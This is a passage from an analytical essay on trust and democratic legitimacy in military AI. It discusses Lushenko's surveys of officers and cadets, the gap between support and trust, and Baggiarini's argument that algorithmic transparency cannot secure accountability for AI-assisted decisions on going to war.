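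| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

The officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or an ally had also adopted it. Trust was almost as high under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67), and the difference was not statistically significant, although Lushenko emphasises international regulation. The officers seem to have wanted some regulation without caring much whose it was.

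Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, which fits oddly with Lushenko's definition of trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A system that kills 1,000 civilians every time is still reliable. One officer wrote of distrusting any system that killed one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans. This officer was judging whether the results were worth the deaths, which is closer to moral approval than to confidence in a machine.

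Lushenko's claim that the results apply to the "war room", where leaders decide on strategy, is also doubtful. The officers read about a technology that army forces were using in a war that had already begun, and an officer who trusts software to find a tank may not trust it to advise a president on starting a war. In his earlier article, Lushenko presented the findings as evidence about trust on the battlefield. He argues that senior officers probably weigh similar things in both places, and suggests that researchers who disagree repeat the experiment with strategic decisions.

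In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 American cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission. This appears to conflict with the Australian survey, in which over 86 percent rated accuracy as important. The countries and questions differ, but the method may also explain some of the contrast. A cadet filling in a list can rate accuracy, safety and human control as all important, whereas in a conjoint experiment she may have to rate an inaccurate system that wins the battle, and her answer shows how much accuracy she would give up.

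### Support without trust

Neither set of results shows whether people support military use of machines they distrust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, surveyed 1,008 American civilians to see whether they supported uses of AI that they distrusted. Respondents often supported a use of AI more than they trusted it, especially in police surveillance. Their reasons included a fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks and a hope that later versions would be more trustworthy.

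Lushenko, a co-author of that study, reported a similar gap among officers at the two war colleges in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). In a separate experiment, also in October 2023, he randomly assigned officers to read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a description without these details. Trust fell furthest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, by 18.8 percent relative to the comparison group. With human oversight, it fell by 10.5 percent. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it.

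*Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026), ANU's announcement of a seminar by Lushenko, gives a broader version of the finding, that people tend to endorse AI systems "despite limited trust".

"Paradox" may be too strong a word, since an officer could rely on a system without trusting it. She could think that an automatic gun makes too many mistakes and still want one on her ship, because missiles arrive faster than her crew can react. The size of the gap between support and trust is also hard to interpret. An officer who rates her support for a system at four out of five and her trust in it at three may simply have a stricter standard for the word "trust".

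Better measurement would start by separating these attitudes. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes between trust, trusting behaviour and trustworthiness. Galliott (2018) had already argued in *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems* that engineering is only part of the challenge of getting soldiers and robots to work together. His title suggests a useful third category, tolerance, between acceptance and trust. A soldier accepts a robot if she agrees that the army should use it, trusts it if she depends on it willingly, and tolerates it if she puts up with it despite her doubts.

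Researchers could ask cadets about each attitude separately and then watch them in an exercise with a robot. Halfway through, the commander would withdraw the order to use it. Cadets who had only tolerated the robot would probably stop using it, as the southern unit would have stopped using its detector, while those who trusted it would carry on. Researchers could then ask those who stopped whether they did so because the robot had missed too many targets or because they thought a machine should not choose whom to kill.

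## Whether transparency can earn public trust in military AI

Cadets can judge a robot by training with it, but most citizens will never see the machines their armed forces use, so they depend on what officials, journalists and researchers tell them. Many writers on military AI want governments to tell the public more, especially about how the algorithms work. Baggiarini thinks this is the wrong thing to ask for, or at least to ask for first.

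### The case for opening the algorithm

The usual argument for transparency is that citizens distrust what they cannot inspect, so a government that showed them how its military AI works would earn their trust. Machine learning makes this inspection difficult. To teach software to recognise a missile launcher, engineers give it many examples instead of writing rules, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. People call such systems black boxes because nobody can tell from those numbers why the software gave a particular answer.

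Australian doctrine expects commanders to be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public. A contributor to The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, argues that a commander who cannot explain why an AI system reached its conclusion may be unable to meet that standard.

The problem is more serious when the decision is whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect AI to affect such decisions in two ways. A system might start hostilities itself, for example by responding automatically to a cyber attack, or software might advise the leaders who decide. AI already influences these decisions indirectly through intelligence work, and contractors have reportedly tested software that predicts enemy attacks.

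A government's warning software might put the chance of a missile attack in the next two days at 70 percent. If ministers then ordered a first strike, voters would want to know where that figure came from. Explaining the algorithm seems the obvious answer.

### In-visibility, anonymity and fragmentation

In her 2024 article on algorithmic war, Baggiarini calls the desire for algorithmic transparency "misguided" because "algorithmic reason", which promises more precise knowledge and more efficient decisions, "naturally conceals" through practices of in-visibility, anonymity and fragmentation. Her objection is not that algorithms are too hard to inspect. Her writing on drones and targeting suggests what each practice involves.

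In her thesis, Baggiarini argues that drone warfare makes the battlefield visible while making the violence invisible, a combination marked by the hyphen in "in-visibility." A drone crew may watch a village for weeks, but people in the crew's own country see almost nothing of the strike. She also points out that as most American troops left Afghanistan at the end of 2014, air attacks there rose dramatically and private contractors stayed behind. An American who judged the war by the number of soldiers coming home would have thought it was ending, and publishing the drones' software would not have corrected that mistake.

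In *Israel's AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza*, a December 2023 commentary in The Conversation, Baggiarini discusses the anonymity of decisions made with Habsora, software that the Israeli military reportedly uses to suggest targets. She argues that there may be no way to know who or what "authored" the output of such a system. The people it selects can become anonymous too. Such software matches patterns, so a man who sufficiently resembles people labelled as combatants may get the same label, even if no analyst has ever learned his name.

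Fragmentation seems to mean that a decision is spread over so many people, firms and machines that nobody sees all of it. Erskine and Miller give good examples, though they do not use the word. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic made its Claude models available to American defence and intelligence agencies through the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. Meta's rules prohibited military uses of its Llama models, but it let partners adapt them under more permissive rules, and Scale AI built a version called Defence Llama. A journalist investigating bad advice from such a system might have to question an agency and three companies, none of which could describe the whole chain.

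The number of decisions makes explanations even less useful. A former head of the Israeli military said that human analysts might produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while Habsora could produce 100 a day. At that rate, a government that explained every recommendation would publish 36,500 explanations a year. According to Responsible Statecraft, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war with Iran and credited AI-assisted systems for the pace. Even if voters read every explanation of why the software picked a target, they would not learn why their country was at war.

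Baggiarini expects the same practices to shape decisions to start wars, and concludes that AI-enabled decisions are likely to undermine democratic legitimacy. A decision has this legitimacy when citizens can know about it, question it and hold its makers to account. In the cabinet example, voters might never learn that software had prompted the strike. If they did, they might be unable to find out which official or company produced the 70 percent figure, or to find anyone who would answer for the whole decision.

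In her talk to the BISA conference, she adds that democratic norms require "multiplicity and struggle", meaning many points of view and open conflict between them. A single number can cut that conflict short. In the 2025 ANU policy report, Erskine similarly warns that software may bring "unwarranted certainty and singularity" to judgements about whether a war is permissible. A minister who cites a 70 percent risk appears to be reporting a fact, but ministers ought to argue about whether that risk justifies killing people.

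This is a strong case against relying on algorithmic transparency alone. It is less convincing as proof that algorithms "naturally" conceal, because governments did the concealing in most of these examples. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, for instance, attributes the shortage of facts about Israel's systems to classified intelligence and wartime disinformation, and advises caution about what the systems can do. Ministers could also hide the reasons for a war long before they had software. A prime minister's hunch leaves no record, whereas Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis note in the ANU report that organisations can at least document what an algorithm recommended. Baggiarini may be right in predicting that AI will make war decisions harder to question, but her prediction should be judged against how cabinets already decide in secret.

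### Did Baggiarini soften her view?

Baggiarini returned to the subject in a policy brief for the ANU report, part of a project that Defence funded. She made three recommendations:

- Social and political forms of transparency should accompany any attempt to make AI technology transparent, "to the extent possible".
- The Australian Defence Force should reassess and strengthen its commitment to its people and to its ethical and legal obligations under international law as it adopts AI.
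- Australia should counter increased militarisation, which she considers a threat to democratic legitimacy, through diplomacy, partnerships for peace and other non-military activities.

The third recommendation goes well beyond AI. It is also awkward advice for a defence department, although officials from foreign affairs and other departments also attended the project's policy roundtable. Baggiarini bases it on the claim that "war and democracy are opposed", which needs more support than a short brief allows. Elected parliaments have voted for wars after long debate, and some of those wars were popular.

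The brief does not define social and political transparency. In the cabinet example, technical transparency would cover the software's data, methods and error rate. Political transparency might cover who bought it, which ministers relied on it, what legal advice they had, how many deaths they expected and what alternatives they rejected. The campaign group Article 36 asks for some of both when it calls on states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any resulting harm.

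The brief's recommendation is milder than the 2024 article. Baggiarini called the desire for algorithmic transparency misguided in the article, but in the brief she accepts transparency as part of democratic legitimacy and objects only to putting technical transparency first or letting it replace political transparency. Her diagnosis has hardly changed, since in both works she argues that people who concentrate on the algorithm overlook the politics around it. The two positions are consistent if "misguided" meant that algorithmic transparency cannot fix the problem by itself, and the brief cites the article as its supporting research. She may have softened her recommendation because officials need advice they can act on.

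If algorithmic reason naturally conceals, it is unclear why political disclosure would succeed where technical disclosure fails. Baggiarini could reply that the concealment happens through political practices, such as using contractors or classifying casualty figures, which governments can change. That reply is sensible, but it makes the concealment less natural than the article suggests.

Baggiarini's brief recommends political transparency as a way to increase "the perception of democratic legitimacy". A government could improve that perception through public relations, such as a well-produced website, without telling citizens anything that would help them challenge a war. She probably does not want this, given her criticism of how officials talked about sacrifice.

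The brief also lists *A King above the Law*, a paper on "autocratic intelligence" and democratic legitimacy in war that Baggiarini presented at an ANU workshop in July 2024. She appears not to have published it. The title suggests a worry about power that escapes legal limits, which matches the brief's warning that AI may enable authoritarian ideals, but the title alone doesn't show her argument.

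### Citizens with less at stake

Transparency helps only if people look at what governments disclose. In *Governing military sacrifice*, Baggiarini (2026) offers a reason why they may not. She examines the citizen-soldier, who has long represented the highest devotion to the nation. After the Vietnam War, politicians and the public became less willing to accept military deaths. Baggiarini argues that governments came to use both drones and private military companies to control the politics of sacrifice. Drones moved crews away from the fighting, and contractors took over some of the work that remained.

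Baggiarini's thesis describes employees of the security company Blackwater assembling missiles and loading them onto Predator drones, a job CIA staff once did. These workers do not serve in uniform, so their deaths are less likely to become national events. Ending conscription had already reduced the number of families with someone at risk.

Bill Owens, whose son died in the Yemen raid, said that for two years the United States had used only missiles and drones in Yemen "because there was not a target worth one American life". If he was right, drones allowed his government to attack people it would not have risked a soldier to attack. A government that expects to lose soldiers has to persuade citizens that its aims are worth those deaths, but it has much less persuading to do when it expects to lose only machines. Baggiarini calls the result an "anti-social" form of war, which limits people's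 ability to criticise and prevent war.

Borrowing to pay for a war can have a similar effect, because citizens who neither fight nor pay higher taxes have little personal reason to ask what the war is for. In a podcast from the Modern War Institute, the political scientist Sarah Kreps discusses how governments increasingly borrow to fund wars, and how deaths and spending affect public support for war in democracies.

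Baggiarini's example complicates the argument because officials used Owens's death to discourage criticism of the raid. A soldier's sacrifice can therefore discourage scrutiny of a war as well as prompt it. But the death also turned Owens's father into a critic whom officials could hardly accuse of insulting the dead.

Baggiarini's interviews help less with this question than with others. She spoke to drone pilots, soldiers, veterans and defence professionals, who can explain how drones have changed their idea of sacrifice but are not the people whose attention she thinks has faded. Researchers could test that claim by comparing how much voters know about a drone campaign and a ground war of similar size, and how often they contact their representatives about each.

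Another objection is that saving soldiers' lives is good, and it would be wrong to keep them in danger so that voters pay attention. In her Deakin profile, Baggiarini grants that avoiding injury and death looks like an ethical good on the surface, but asks what else a society gives up when it pursues this through technology. She can ask this without supporting a return to conscription. A parliament could require a vote and a published count of the dead before each extension of a drone campaign. Citizens would then have regular occasions to object, even if none of their country's soldiers had died.

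### What inspection could secure

Some of Baggiarini's colleagues on the ANU project expect more from technical oversight than she does. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, lists several ways AI could lead a state into war by mistake. Engineers may train a system badly, an enemy may tamper with its data, or two states' systems may interact in ways nobody intended. She suggests that Defence write contracts that give it a clear view of a supplier's data, training process and system limitations.

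This would be useful to the cabinet with the warning software. Defence analysts might discover that the supplier had trained it on the behaviour of a different country's missile forces, and tell ministers to ignore the 70 percent figure. Algorithmic transparency could then prevent a war, which is a good reason not to dismiss it. But Defence would get this information under the contract, and the public would not. Deeks goes further by recommending openness about reviews of AI errors in the field, modelled on reviews of civilian casualties. Citizens could at least learn from those reviews what had gone wrong.

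Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, both at ANU's School of Engineering, want trained experts to assess the risks of software that informs decisions to use force. The experts would also identify events that require a new assessment, such as a major update. Assaad and Williams suggest that governments might set up an independent regulator, and take nuclear safety as a starting point.

Their proposal suggests a good reply to Baggiarini. Most airline passengers couldn't understand an aircraft's software, but they board because they believe competent inspectors have checked it and could ground the plane. Citizens may not need to see inside military AI either, if they have reason to trust an inspector who can. The comparison is limited, though, because plane crashes become public, while a government can keep a false warning of attack secret for decades. A regulator could also certify that the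 cabinet's software predicts attacks accurately without having any authority to decide whether ministers should strike first.

Another participant, Mitja Sienknecht, proposes an oversight body that comes closer to the political question. It would include people from civil society, law and ethics as well as developers. It would only advise those deciding whether to use force, and the public would need to know when ministers had rejected its advice.

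Assaad challenges the idea of anonymity more directly in an article for The Conversation, republished by Asia Times. She argues that responsibility always rests with people because they make choices at every stage of a system's life, from planning and design to operation and maintenance. She notes that nobody asks whether a landmine was at fault. She also holds the government responsible for the misconduct in Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used an automated system to calculate welfare debts.

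Assaad is right that a machine cannot take the blame, and her argument is a useful answer to officials who would like it to. It does not fully answer Baggiarini, who can agree that somebody is responsible and still doubt that citizens will find out who. It took a royal commission to establish in detail what ministers and officials had done in Robodebt. Investigators of a war would also face classified records and foreign suppliers. The Accountable Officers in Defence's 2026 policy should make their search easier, but identifying an officer is not the same as holding that officer accountable. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) draws this distinction in a section heading, "Traceability is not Accountability". Somebody must also have the power to question the officer and impose a penalty.

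### From legitimacy to trust

Baggiarini's article and brief are about legitimacy, so applying them to trust requires an inference. People often distrust a legitimate decision or trust an illegitimate one, because trust is an attitude, while legitimacy depends partly on what citizens can find out and do.

The public can easily trust an illegitimate decision. If the cabinet hid the software's role, struck first and won quickly, its popularity might rise sharply. Voters would trust ministers whose decision they had no chance to question. The public can also distrust a legitimate decision. Even if ministers published their evidence, explained the software's record, debated the strike in parliament and won the vote, many citizens who remember the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003 would not believe them.

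Baggiarini comes closest to addressing public trust at the end of her commentary on Habsora. She writes that trust in "governments, institutions, and militaries is eroding" and that it needs to be restored if armed forces are to use AI widely. Until then, she would keep machine learning out of targeting. She locates the problem in institutions, not in the machines. In the same article, she worries that people may trust the machines too readily, and mentions that Habsora's name, "the Gospel", evokes the infallible word of God. Serhan (2024) later gave this worry some support in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm*, which reported that Israeli officers sometimes deferred to programs that suggested targets.

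If the inference from legitimacy to trust is sound, an open algorithm would give citizens some reason to trust the software's performance, but little reason to trust the government that uses it. To trust the government, they would need to know what it wants from the war and whether they can stop it. Even full disclosure might not raise trust. If ministers admitted that the warning software had raised four false alarms in the past year, many voters would justifiably trust them less the next time ministers cited its warnings.
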